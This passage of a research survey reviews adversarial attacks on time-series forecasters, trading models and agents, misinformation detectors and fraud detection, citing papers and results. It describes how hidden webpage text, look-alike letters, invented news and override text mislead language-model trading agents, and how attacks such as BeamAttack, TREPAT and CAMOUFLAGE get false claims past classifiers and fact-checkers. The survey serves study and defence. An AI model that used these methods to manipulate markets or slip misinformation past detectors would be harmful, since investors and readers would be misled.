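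The low figures for Chronos are harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues didn't run PGD on it or on TabPFN-TS. Both models sort numbers into bins, much as a language model cuts text into tokens, and this blocks the ordinary gradient. Attackers have got around the same obstacle in text by using the gradient to rank swaps or by optimising probabilities, and similar methods might work here.

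All six models were pretrained, so the test can't show whether pretraining makes a model fragile. *TS-Fault* (2026) compares three of them with 18 other models, using faults rather than deliberate attacks to disrupt a series' usual patterns. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were among the better models on clean data but ranked as the three least robust of the 21. This may be because they rely on patterns learned from other series, such as regular cycles, and can't adapt when the new series breaks them. Chronos did almost as badly as TimesFM in this test, so its moderate results under SimBA don't mean it copes well with bad data in general.

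### Language models as forecasters

Some forecasting systems use a general-purpose language model. LLMTime writes the past values as text and prompts a model such as GPT-4 to continue the sequence. Time-LLM converts the series into a form that a language model can process. These models often run on someone else's servers, so Liu, Jiang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could only send queries and knew neither the training data nor the future values.

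Their attack tries to turn the forecast into white noise, a series of unrelated random values. The attacker queries the model with the original window $x$ and again after adding a small random signal $\theta$. They then estimate a gradient from the change in the distance to a white-noise target $\mathcal{Y}$:

$$g=\frac{L\big(f(x+\theta),\,\mathcal{Y}\big)-L\big(f(x),\,\mathcal{Y}\big)}{\theta}$$

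An FGSM step then uses only the sign of $g$.

This estimate contains very little information. Its numerator is one number for the whole window, while $\theta$ has a separate entry for each time step, so dividing by $\theta$ gives either the random signal's pattern of signs or the exact opposite pattern. An attacker who uses a single estimate is choosing between only these two patterns. The attack therefore takes little computation, but it can easily miss the most harmful changes.

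The table gives the mean squared error on ETTh1, one of the five datasets in the test. The models read 96 values and forecast the next 48. The random noise had the same strength as the attack.

| Model | No change | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-3.5 | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.085 |
| LLMTime with GPT-4 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| LLMTime with Llama 2 | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.091 |
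| LLMTime with Mistral | 0.097 | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Time-LLM with GPT-2 | 0.089 | 0.102 | 0.099 |
| TimeGPT | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| iTransformer | 0.071 | 0.072 | 0.075 |

The attack raised the error of LLMTime with GPT-4 by 17%, compared with 7% for random noise. It barely affected TimeGPT, a commercial forecasting model trained on time series, and it raised Time-LLM's error slightly less than random noise did. Liu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that forecasters based on large language models are more vulnerable than ordinary ones. On ETTh1, though, the attack raised the error of iTransformer, an ordinary network trained on that dataset, by about 6%, a larger increase than for TimeGPT or LLMTime with Mistral.

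An attacker who can alter only the original readings would probably do less damage than this, because the attack computes its changes separately for each window. A stronger search could do more damage. The language models date from 2023 or earlier, so a company using a newer one would have to run its own test.

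## Can altered prices or news mislead a trading model?

A trading model predicts whether a price will rise or fall, and separate rules turn the prediction into an order to buy or sell. The model may use market data, such as recent prices and orders, or text, such as headlines and social media posts. Outsiders can add to both by placing orders or publishing posts, but they usually can't edit existing data or text. Some attacks rely on such edits anyway. The attack on probabilistic forecasts of S&P 500 shares, for example, altered past prices that other traders would already have seen.

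### Adding orders to the order book

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the prices at which traders are offering to buy or sell and the number of shares at each price. All traders receive the same book, so an attacker can change a model's input just by placing orders. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) tested how well such an attack works.

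Their attacker may add whole numbers of shares at the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices, but can't change the prices or remove anyone else's orders. The victim models reduce each snapshot of the book to one number, the size-weighted average:

$$\text{SWA}=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{20} p_j\,s_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{20} s_j}$$

Here $j$ runs over the twenty prices, ten for buying and ten for selling, $p_j$ is the price, and $s_j$ is the number of shares in the orders at that price. Suppose the book contains only an offer to buy 1,000 shares at \$9.00 and an offer to sell 1,000 at \$9.01. The average is \$9.005. If the attacker offers to sell another 1,000 shares at \$9.01, the average rises to about \$9.007, although nobody has traded and extra supply normally suggests a lower price.

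Each model reads 6,000 of these averages, covering one minute, and predicts whether the average will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The attack is white-box and can use orders worth up to \$100,000, and the table compares it with random orders worth over \$2 million. The last column gives the average value of the orders in a successful attack.

| Share | Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, random orders | Accuracy, attack | Value of orders |
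|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | \$26,808 |
| Ford | Plain neural network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | \$24,055 |
| Ford | Recurrent network | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | \$10,340 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4% | 35.0% | 19.5% | \$34,513 |
| General Electric | Plain neural network | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | \$23,853 |
| General Electric | Recurrent network | 35.7% | 33.0% | 20.6% | \$12,580 |
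| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | \$53,805 |
| Nvidia | Plain neural network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | \$49,556 |
| Nvidia | Recurrent network | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | \$5,327 |

Guessing would give 33.3%, so the models were barely better than chance to begin with. Goldblum and colleagues note that profitable models typically beat guessing by only a few percentage points.

The plain neural network was the most accurate model for Ford and General Electric, and it also lost the most accuracy under attack. The recurrent network appears more robust, but this may be gradient masking, as with TimeMoE, because it was the easiest to fool with orders designed using other models. Nvidia was hard to attack because its shares cost about \$180, compared with \$9 for Ford, and traded less, so adding whole shares moved the average in coarse steps.

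The attacker needs enough money to pay for the orders if they all go through, but few do in such a short time. Prices also rose about as often as they fell, so the average cost of an attack was under \$1 before fees, though a single attack could cost much more. The simulation replays historical data, so other traders never react to the attacker's orders.

This attacker knows the model, the correct answer and the whole minute of data in advance, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested a more realistic attacker, who prepares one fixed sequence of orders on a surrogate model and uses it on later data. For Ford stock, sequences designed on one type of model fooled another type 12% to 40% of the time, while adding about 1% to the shares on the order book. These rates exclude inputs the model already got wrong and inputs that already had the target label, so they cover only about a quarter of all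 inputs.

### When do misleading orders break the law?

Some of these attacks placed orders at the edges of the order book, much as human traders do when spoofing. Spoofers place orders to fake supply or demand, often planning to cancel them before anyone accepts. Goldblum and colleagues warn that regulators may find optimised orders harder to detect than handmade ones.

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing in futures and related markets. It defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. For shares, US authorities rely on older and broader rules against manipulation. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits orders that give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and the United Kingdom kept this rule after leaving the EU.

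Honest traders often cancel orders, so under the US definition of spoofing, a case depends on whether the trader intended to cancel the order when placing it. An attacker who is willing to let the orders go through might not meet that definition. The attacker could still break the broader rules, since the orders are meant to mislead, and it makes no obvious difference whether they mislead a person or a program.

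### Altering the price feed

An attacker who controls the price feed can change the prices. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) considers a hacker who intercepts the data between a broker and a customer, a dishonest broker, and a hacker who has broken into an honest broker's systems.

Prices change too quickly for the attacker to design a new perturbation for each input, so the attacker computes one perturbation from 120 samples of past data and adds it to whatever prices arrive later, much as a universal trigger works on many texts. The attacker wants the model to always predict a rise. The perturbation changes prices by about 0.02% on average, or roughly 4 cents for a \$141 share.

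The attack targeted three neural networks that read 25 minutes of prices and predict whether the share will rise or fall over the next five minutes. Without an attack, they were right about two-thirds of the time. Under attack, they predicted a rise in more than 92% of cases on average, over six weeks of later data. Half of the test cases were real rises, so the models probably predicted a rise about half the time without the attack. The attack would then have added about 40 percentage points, while random changes of the same size added 2 points or less.

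The perturbation generally worked less well as the weeks passed. It did worst in a week of sharp market falls, when recent prices showed a strong downward trend. Perturbations made for one network worked on the other two 93% to 95% of the time. However, all three networks used the same 17 features and shared some code, so a trading firm's private model could be much harder to fool.

Nehemya and colleagues also tested separately sampled windows, changing the price at each position by a different amount. The effect could be much smaller on a continuous feed, where a trading program may store each price only once, so that the price keeps the same change as it moves through the window. Forecasting attacks that treat each window separately have the same limitation.

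### One changed word in a tweet

Outsiders can more easily feed altered text to models that read social media. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three models that use tweets and past prices to predict whether a share will rise or fall. The attacker can't edit other people's tweets, so they repost one with a single word changed, and the model reads both versions.

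In one example, a tweet says that the mining company BHP will split off some of its assets, with details expected to be "filled in" on Tuesday. The attacker's copy replaces "filled" with "exercised". Adding this copy to the model's input changed the prediction from a rise to a fall.

The attack chooses which tweet to alter, which word to replace and which synonym to use. It treats these yes-or-no choices as adjustable numbers and optimises them with the model's gradient, so the attacker needs access to the model. Replacing one word in one tweet changed 12% to 20% of predictions, depending on the model and the search method, compared with 4.5% to 12% for random changes. The attack worked much better when the altered tweet replaced the original, but an ordinary user can't make that replacement.

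Xie and colleagues attacked only correct predictions, so the models' F1 score started at 1. It fell to between 0.78 and 0.88. A real attacker wouldn't know which predictions were correct, and reversing a wrong one would make it right. Xie and colleagues report that the best models for daily share movements are right only about 60% of the time, so reversing 100 of those models' predictions at random would make about 60 wrong and about 40 right.

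In a trading simulation lasting about two years, a \$10,000 portfolio ended at 75% of its starting value without the attack and 43% with it. The attack cost the investor \$3,200 on top of the \$2,500 the strategy lost on its own. If the simulation also attacked only correct predictions, a real attacker would probably do less damage.

### Altered and invented headlines

Newer trading systems use language models to judge the news. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built one that combines a price forecast with a language model's rating of each headline as good or bad for a company. They tested two changes that a human reader can't see:

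- **Look-alike letters:** The attacker replaces letters in the company's name, so that the system can't match the headline to a share and misses a chance to trade.
- **Hidden text:** The attacker adds a sentence about heavy losses, for example, to the code of a webpage. The browser doesn't display it, but the language model reads it.

FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, failed on 99% of headlines with look-alike letters and 67% of those with hidden text. Rizvani and colleagues then altered headlines on just one day of a 14-month simulation. The trading system's total return fell by about 3% on average, and in the worst case its annual return fell by 17.7 percentage points. It still made a profit on average, so the owner might not notice the attack. The attacker would have to write the headline, as a dishonest editor could, or intercept it on its way to the system. Software that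 normalises characters and reads only displayed text would undo both the look-alike letters and the hidden text.

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) made visible but subtle edits to news for an agent, a language model that makes Bitcoin trading decisions by itself. The edits included changing a figure, reversing a trend or giving a different cause for an event. The attack changed 26.67% of the agent's decisions, but the altered articles made up 69% of the news the agent retrieved. The attack also added biases such as overconfidence to the agent's instructions, which someone who can only publish news couldn't do. Showing the agent evidence from past prices made it more resistant.

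An attacker can also invent news. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, added made-up news and market commentary to the input of a trading agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap language model. Across 15 US shares, this changed the agent's decision 62% of the time. Text meant to override the agent's instructions succeeded only 14% of the time. Two short reports, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about a finance chief admitting to inflating revenue, worked every time on all 15 shares.

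Removing either the source or the urgent phrasing from the arrest story cut its success rate from 100% to zero, even though the claim stayed the same. This result comes from five repetitions on a single share, so it may not hold elsewhere. A set of false technical indicators changed 91% of the agent's decisions when it had planned to do nothing, but only 12% when it had planned to buy.

More capable models were not reliably safer. On five of the strongest attacks, GPT-5 changed its decision 45% of the time and the older GPT-4o 44%. Wang and Saxena also compared false items labelled as adversarial with the same items mixed into the news without a label:

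| Model | Decisions changed, labelled | Decisions changed, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have looked immune in a test with labelled items. The labelled items also appeared in a different place in the input, so the label may not explain the whole difference.

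Invented news is an adversarial input only in a loose sense. If a chief executive really had been arrested, selling might be sensible, and a person who believed the report might also sell. The agent's mistake is acting on one unconfirmed report, which is a different weakness from reversing a prediction because "filled" was changed to "exercised".

### From a wrong prediction to a loss

A changed decision may cost the victim very little, because the outcome also depends on how prices move afterwards. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the agent had \$10,000 of its own and could borrow another \$10,000. A single false story raised the final value of the account by an average of only \$30 or \$125, depending on the type of story. Over two months of repeated attacks, false good news left the victim \$1,309 better off on average, mostly because of one share that rose, while false bad news left it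 \$309 worse off.

The attacker would also find it hard to profit. They would have to trade before the victim, pay their own trading costs, and hope that the victim's order moves the price. Wang and Saxena estimate that an order of about \$16,000 would create a price difference worth \$5 to \$20 in a thinly traded share, and less in a large company's share. An attacker would therefore need to mislead many agents at once, or one that controls far more money.

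Other traders limit the effect too. If a misled model sells a share too cheaply, others can buy it, which tends to bring the price back up. They may also profit at the victim's expense. Simulations that replay past prices can't show either effect.

Outsiders can't rewrite an exchange's records, so an attack on one customer's price feed makes it differ from everyone else's. A trader could detect the attack by comparing feeds from several brokers, although Nehemya and colleagues note that this costs money and that unaltered feeds can also differ slightly in timing.

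The trader's own rules, such as a limit on the size of each trade, can also reduce the loss from a false headline, even if the headline fully misleads the model. But Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined seven published programs for trading agents and found that none had a mechanism outside the language model to enforce a position limit or an automatic sale after a set loss.

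### False messages that moved real markets

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. US shares briefly lost about \$136 billion in value. The fall took one minute or less according to Xie and colleagues, and three or less according to Wang and Saxena. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by \$2.2 billion in 16 minutes. On 7 April 2025, US share prices jumped after a false headline that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs, and fell back when the White House denied it.

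Even an absurd headline can have some effect. The Benton Institute's *Why fake news is a problem for Wall Street* describes how Dow Jones, during a technical test, mistakenly published a headline saying that Google would buy Apple for \$9 billion. Apple's share price rose briefly to about \$158 before falling back to around \$155, and observers blamed trading programs.

These messages were plain statements that seemed to come from a trusted source. They could mislead people as well as software, and none needed adversarial optimisation. It's unclear how much of the trading in 2013 was automated. An attacker who can publish under a trusted name gains little from a subtle perturbation unless the change has to stay hidden from human readers.

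Trading agents could make such messages more dangerous if many react the same way. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, three language models from 2026 each sold their whole position after one fake headline, and again after reading the Emulex press release. Wang and Saxena then put hundreds of agents that made the same decisions into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one headline caused a crash in every run, because they all sold everything at almost the same time. Real agents are likely to hold different shares and react at different speeds, which would spread out the selling.

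US exchanges pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast, but in the simulation, none of the 300 runs with a fake headline triggered this pause. Automatic trading halts that didn't wait for the language model prevented the crash, and so did strict loss limits outside the model.

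## What do these attacks do to misinformation detection?

Some misinformation detectors assess the writing style of news articles, while others look for propaganda techniques, track the spread of a rumour, or compare a claim with evidence. An attacker only has to change what a detector analyses, so an attack that works on one kind of detector may fail on another.

*Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduces BODEGA, a benchmark that tests attacks on four misinformation detection tasks. All four victim models give one of two labels, roughly "credible" or "not credible", but the labels mean something different in each task.

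### What the four systems judge

The **hyperpartisan news** classifier labels an article from its full text alone, with no outside information. It is trained on about 60,000 articles whose labels come from journalists' ratings of the outlets, not of the individual stories. It therefore learns how partisan outlets write, and may flag a true story from one of them. A long article gives the attacker hundreds of words to alter, most of which hardly affect the message. In a report on the fighting in Aleppo, changing one mention of "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo" flipped the label without changing the rest of the story.

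**Propaganda.** The classifier labels a sentence as propaganda if it uses any of 14 techniques, such as flag-waving, even if the sentence is true. Because this task depends on wording, replacing words with synonyms can work well. A recurrent network classified a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" as propaganda with 95% confidence. After BERT-Attack replaced "Despite" with "Given" and left "hysteria" in place, the network classified the sentence as not propaganda with 55% confidence.

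In fact-checking, the classifier reads a one-sentence claim together with sentences from Wikipedia and decides whether they support or refute it. Small edits can change the claim's meaning, so the correct label may change too. BERT-Attack changed the date of the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986 to 1987 and counted the new label as a success. But the evidence gives 1986, so a classifier that rejects the altered claim is right. In another case, replacing a comma with a question mark flipped the label, which is a real error.

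A rumour is information without a reliable source, and it may turn out to be true. Some rumour detectors use data on who shares a post and how it spreads, which rewording doesn't directly change. In BODEGA, the detector uses only the text of the first post and its replies, joined together. Each reply may contain a hint about credibility, so the attacker often has to change many replies, including ones other people wrote.

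### How BODEGA scores an attack

BODEGA gives each altered text a score from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \text{label changed} \times \text{meaning kept} \times \text{characters kept}$$

The first factor is 1 if the victim model's label changed and 0 if it didn't. The second comes from BLEURT, a model that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. The third is 1 minus the ratio of the Levenshtein distance to the length of the longer text.

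Suppose an attacker changes 10 characters in a 200-character post. The character factor is $1 - 10/200 = 0.95$. If the BLEURT score for similarity in meaning is 0.80 and the label changes, the attack scores $1 \times 0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.76$. If the label stays the same, the score is zero, even if the rewording preserves the meaning well. An attack that scores 0.76 and 0.60 on two posts and fails on two others averages 0.34.

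The average combines how often an attack succeeds with how well its edits preserve the text, so an attack that flips every label with edits scoring 0.45 each gets the same average as one that flips half of them with edits scoring 0.90. The score also penalises faithful paraphrases. One that keeps 0.9 of the meaning but only 0.4 of the characters gets 0.36, whereas changing 1986 to 1987 alters a single character and would get about 0.60 even if BLEURT rated the meaning at only 0.6.

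### Which tasks were easiest to attack?

Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks on four victim models: a small recurrent network, BERT, and versions of Google's Gemma language model with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The attacker could see the victim model's probabilities and send unlimited queries. The table gives averages across the victim models for BERT-Attack, the best attack on three tasks. The genetic attack did slightly better on propaganda, with a score of 0.49, but needed 887 queries per sentence.

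| Task | Labels changed | Meaning kept | Characters kept | BODEGA score | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 83% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 153 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 910 |
| Propaganda | 72% | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 76 |
| Rumours | 62% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 860 |

Fact-checking and hyperpartisan news detection were the easiest tasks to attack, and rumour detection was the hardest. But these figures include label changes in either direction, even those that correct a mistake, whereas someone spreading a rumour only wants to change "rumour" to "not a rumour".

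Rumour detection looked much weaker when the researchers tested only attacks that tried to make the model label rumours it had caught as credible. The best attack's score rose from 0.20 to 0.39 against BERT and from 0.32 to 0.62 against the recurrent network. Propaganda detection also became easier to attack for three of the four models. Only about a third of the texts in each task are non-credible, so the classifiers may favour the "credible" label, making it easier to switch their answer to it.

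Larger models were no safer overall. In fact-checking, the best attack scored 0.52 against the larger Gemma model, 27% higher than the 0.41 it scored against BERT. BERT was the most robust of the three pretrained models on every task except hyperpartisan news, where the larger Gemma did best by a wide margin. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that smaller models may suit this work better, but their smallest model, the recurrent network, was the weakest on all four tasks. They also trained Gemma with a memory-saving method that they didn't use for BERT, so size may not explain the whole difference. Howe and colleagues tested the effect of model size on other tasks under more controlled conditions and also found no consistent benefit from larger models.

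To check whether the scores could be trusted, the researchers read the 20 highest-scoring texts from each task, all made by BERT-Attack against the recurrent network. In 14 of the 80, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of those were rumours and five were fact-checking claims. The share of texts with such changes is probably higher among the attack's lower-scoring successes.

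### What people thought of the CheckThat! entries

In 2024, CheckThat!, an annual set of competitions on misinformation detection, used BODEGA for a contest between attackers. Teams altered texts from the four tasks and from a collection of posts about COVID-19. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes one entry and states that the aim was to get the highest possible BODEGA score. The victim models included a version of RoBERTa that had already been adversarially trained.

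OpenFact, which combined several attack methods, was the top entry according to Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. It changed 71% to 100% of the labels assigned by BERT and RoBERTa, with BLEURT scores of 0.75 to 0.92 for preserving meaning.

The entry from Fazla and colleagues came last in the competition's human check. People judged that 7% of its texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. In one nonsensical text, the claim that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being together" became "stopped being pants".

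All the texts in this check came from fact-checking, and 96% were attacks on the hardened RoBERTa. In Fazla and colleagues' automatic evaluation on the same task and model, their attack changed every label and got a BLEURT score of 0.84 for preserving meaning. Its overall score of 0.82 was its best against RoBERTa on any task, and slightly better than OpenFact's. If the 7% held for all the texts in that evaluation, the success rate would fall from 100% to about 7%.

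Fact-checking is a strict test of whether an attack preserves meaning, because one wrong date or name changes a claim. The same attack might do better on long news articles. But more than one team's attacks changed the meaning of the text. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) reports that the competition's automatic measures matched human judgement poorly, and that word-replacement attacks often changed the meaning of a whole phrase.

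### BeamAttack trades queries for success

The attack behind that entry, BeamAttack, extends an earlier method of the same name. Like BERT-Attack, it ranks words by importance and takes replacements from a language model. At each step it can replace a word, delete it or leave it unchanged, and it keeps the 10 to 60 most promising versions. Once it has found several versions that change the classifier's label, usually ten, it returns the one that BLEURT rates closest to the original.

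This last step helps explain the gap between the automatic and human scores. BeamAttack uses BLEURT to choose its texts, and BODEGA then uses BLEURT to score them, so any BLEURT error in the attacker's favour is likely to affect both the choice and the score.

The table compares BeamAttack with BERT-Attack against the hardened RoBERTa.

| Task | BERT-Attack: labels changed | BERT-Attack: queries | BeamAttack: labels changed | BeamAttack: queries |
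|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 67% | 1,782 | 100% | 4,597 |
| Propaganda | 32% | 118 | 97% | 10,287 |
| Fact-checking | 79% | 164 | 100% | 499 |
| Rumours | 41% | 952 | 87% | 15,458 |
| COVID-19 posts | 68% | 198 | 100% | 6,491 |

Across all tasks and victim models, BeamAttack changed 97.16% of labels, though the paper's abstract gives a figure of over 99%. Its lowest rate was 80%, against BERT on the rumour task. Most of its successful adversarial texts differed from the original by a single word.

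BeamAttack inserted "facts" 559 times and "advertisement" 488 times, often where they made no sense. Fazla and colleagues suspect that "facts" makes the classifier more likely to label a text as factual. If so, the classifiers had learned a shortcut much like the ones that universal triggers exploit.

### What if the attacker gets only 50 tries?

Nobody could submit 15,000 versions of a post to a social network without attracting attention. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion cite estimates that platforms allow between 10 and 100 posts a day, and limit attackers to 50 queries per text. Their own attack, TREPAT, works as follows:

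1. Split the text into sentences or shorter phrases.
2. Ask a language model for several rewordings of each piece.
3. Compare each rewording with the original and break it into separate changes. For example, one rewording of a sentence about food prices gives "rise of" to "surge in" and "discontent" to "unease".
4. Apply these changes in different combinations, keeping the five most promising versions at each step, until the label changes or the queries run out.

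A simpler version skips the last two steps and submits the rewordings whole. The table shows the share of BERT's labels changed within 50 queries.

| Task | Average length in words | BERT-Attack | TREPAT, separate changes | TREPAT, whole rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 30.9% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
| Rumours | 320 | 5.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
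| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

The query limit makes hyperpartisan news detection look like one of the hardest tasks to attack, when it had earlier looked like one of the easiest. BERT-Attack changed 90% of the labels with unlimited queries but none with 50, because it first tests each word's importance and runs out of queries before it replaces any words.

TREPAT leads BERT-Attack on long texts partly because of this wasteful start. When BERT-Attack chose words at random instead, it changed 11% of BERT's news labels. Against the smaller Gemma model, it changed 27.8%, more than either version of TREPAT did. BeamAttack also caught up once the limit rose to 250 queries.

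Rewording the whole text flips more labels than making separate changes, but it preserves less of the meaning. Against the larger Gemma model, whole rewordings changed 75% of the propaganda labels, with a BLEURT score of 0.41 for preserved meaning. Separate changes scored 0.72 but changed only 39% of the labels.

Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best rival attack for each task and model, without knowing which attack had produced which text. They thought TREPAT kept the meaning better in 64% of propaganda cases, 66% of fact-checking cases, 69% of rumours and 75% of news articles. The results for naturalness were close to even, though the rival won 60% of the fact-checking cases. When both linguists made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time about meaning but only 63% of the time about naturalness. Guessing would produce 50% agreement.

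These are comparisons, so they don't show how many of TREPAT's texts kept their meaning. One original text said that Sleipnir, the horse of Norse myth, has eight legs. BERT-Attack changed this to six legs, and TREPAT changed it to "eight hooves!" TREPAT's version is closer to the original, but few editors would accept it as the same sentence.

Like BeamAttack, TREPAT needs the victim model's probability to choose between versions of a text, which an ordinary user normally can't see because they learn only whether a post was accepted. Przybyła and colleagues kept this requirement so that companies could use TREPAT to test their own filters but outsiders couldn't easily use it against them.

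### Giving a false story a respectable tone

A more basic weakness of classifiers that judge style is that anyone can write in a different style. A writer could change "SHOCKING: officials HIDE the deadly truth about our water!" to "City officials have not disclosed test results that show contamination in the water supply, according to two people familiar with the matter." If the first story is false, so is the second, but the second sounds like it came from a reputable newspaper.

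This kind of style rewriting doesn't fit the usual perturbation budgets because it may change almost every word. BODEGA would give it a low score for characters kept. But the wording doesn't matter to someone spreading a false story, as long as readers still believe it.

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, study style rewriting by language models and propose SheepDog, a detector meant to withstand it. During training, SheepDog learns to give the same label to an article and to versions of it that a language model has rewritten in other styles. This makes tone a poor clue, so the detector has to rely more on content.

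This can only help if the content contains signs that the story is false. Without outside evidence, a detector cannot determine whether the water tests exist. A calm, specific and false report about a new event may contain no such signs.

TREPAT offers some indirect evidence that style matters. It compared six rewording prompts and found that asking for a less formal style worked best for news articles, propaganda and fact-checking claims, while asking for a more formal style worked best for Twitter threads. Moving a text away from its usual style seems to confuse classifiers. But the test counted label changes in both directions, so it doesn't show that a respectable tone gets false stories past a classifier.

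### Systems that look for evidence

Detectors that search for evidence should be much less sensitive to tone, because they compare a claim with the documents they retrieve. An attacker can't easily change those documents, but rewording the claim might make the detector retrieve irrelevant documents or misjudge relevant ones.

Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CAMOUFLAGE* with two language-model agents. One agent rewrites the claim, and the other uses failed attempts to revise the first agent's instructions. The attack receives only a "true" or "false" answer from the victim model and can query it at most ten times, so the access it requires is far more realistic than what BeamAttack needs.

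They attacked four systems with 500 statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had judged. ICL and Verifact are based on academic designs that use web search and a language model. ClaimBuster is an older fact-checking service run by researchers, and Perplexity is a commercial search service. The attack success rates cover only claims that the system judged correctly before the attack. The last column shows the effect of a defence that first rewrites each claim in simpler language.

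| System | Accuracy, no attack | Best older attack | CAMOUFLAGE | CAMOUFLAGE after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 71.2% | 3.9% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 2.2% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 26.6% | 97.0% | 58.3% |
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 1.2% | 20.0% | 10.4% |

The average success rate is 46.9%, but ClaimBuster's results inflate it. Without them, the average is about 30%. ClaimBuster often returned a "not enough information" result for rewritten claims, which Bethany and colleagues counted as a wrong answer. A platform that sent such cases to a person wouldn't have been fooled.

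The older attacks, including TextFooler and DeepWordBug, had less information to work with than CAMOUFLAGE, which partly explains the gap in the table. They need probabilities, so Bethany and colleagues ran them on a surrogate model, while CAMOUFLAGE got feedback from the real system.

Some of CAMOUFLAGE's successes may also be due to inconsistency in the systems it attacks. A system that uses a language model and a live search can give different answers to the same claim at different times, and CAMOUFLAGE has ten chances to get a wrong answer.

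### Did the rewritten claims still say the same thing?

Three graduate students judged 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims. They agreed completely on whether the text was coherent and fairly well on whether it kept its meaning. Bethany and colleagues used these ratings to set strict limits for two automatic similarity scores and added a check by another language model. On the 200 pairs, the combined checks accepted no rewrite that the students had rejected.

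That result is encouraging but somewhat inflated, because the limits were set partly using the same pairs. The students didn't rate the final successful attacks, so there is no figure from human ratings to compare with BeamAttack's 7%.

The successful rewrites used words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" more often than the originals, which gives reason to doubt their success. "The mayor reportedly might have taken a bribe" can be true when "The mayor took a bribe" is false. A system that changes its answer may be responding to the weaker claim, although a casual reader could still take away the same accusation.

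The rewrites were also 28% to 54% longer than the original claims and harder to read, which is why the defence simplifies them. The defence cut the attacks' success rate by 40% to 65%, but Bethany and colleagues applied it to attacks that had already succeeded without it. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for rewrites that still fool the classifier after being simplified.

### What about real platforms?

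Besides a post's text, social networks can consider how old the account is, what it has posted before and who shares its posts. Users also report posts, and human moderators review some of them. An attacker who posts 50 versions of the same story may get the classifier to mislabel one but still lose the account for posting near-copies.

Published attacks rarely include any of this. Przybyła and colleagues point out that platforms reveal almost nothing about their automatic moderation, so researchers have to guess at the models and the training data. Attacking a live platform would also break its rules, could be illegal and might spread the misinformation used in the test. ClaimBuster and Perplexity are real services, but they check claims on request and don't decide what stays on a social network.

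Some of the benchmark's assumptions also favour the attacker. BODEGA lets the attacker change every reply in a rumour thread and the Wikipedia evidence behind a claim. An attacker could post replies from fake accounts or edit Wikipedia, but other people would see those changes and could undo them.

The effect of a flipped label depends on how the platform uses it. If the classifier removes posts automatically, a successful attack keeps the post online until someone reports it, and many people may have read it by then. If the classifier only decides which posts moderators see first, the attack moves the post down the queue. Przybyła and colleagues recommend the second arrangement because people can easily spot many altered texts, but it works only if moderators reach those texts in the queue.

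## What do these attacks do to fraud detection?

An attacker has less freedom against fraud detection than with text or price data. A bank judges each payment against the account's history, which the attacker can't rewrite, and the attacker may lose a stolen card with every failed attempt.

### From a payment to a decision

When a customer sends money online, the bank receives a few raw fields, such as the amount, the time, the recipient's account number and the internet address the order came from. Software combines these with the customer's earlier payments to compute aggregated features, such as the number of payments in the last hour, the total sent in the last 30 days, and whether the recipient is new. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) uses several sets of features, one of which has 26 aggregated features and only one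 raw field, the amount.

A classifier turns the features into a risk score. Card systems often add rules written by people. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rules and the classifier together pick out the most suspicious payments for investigators.

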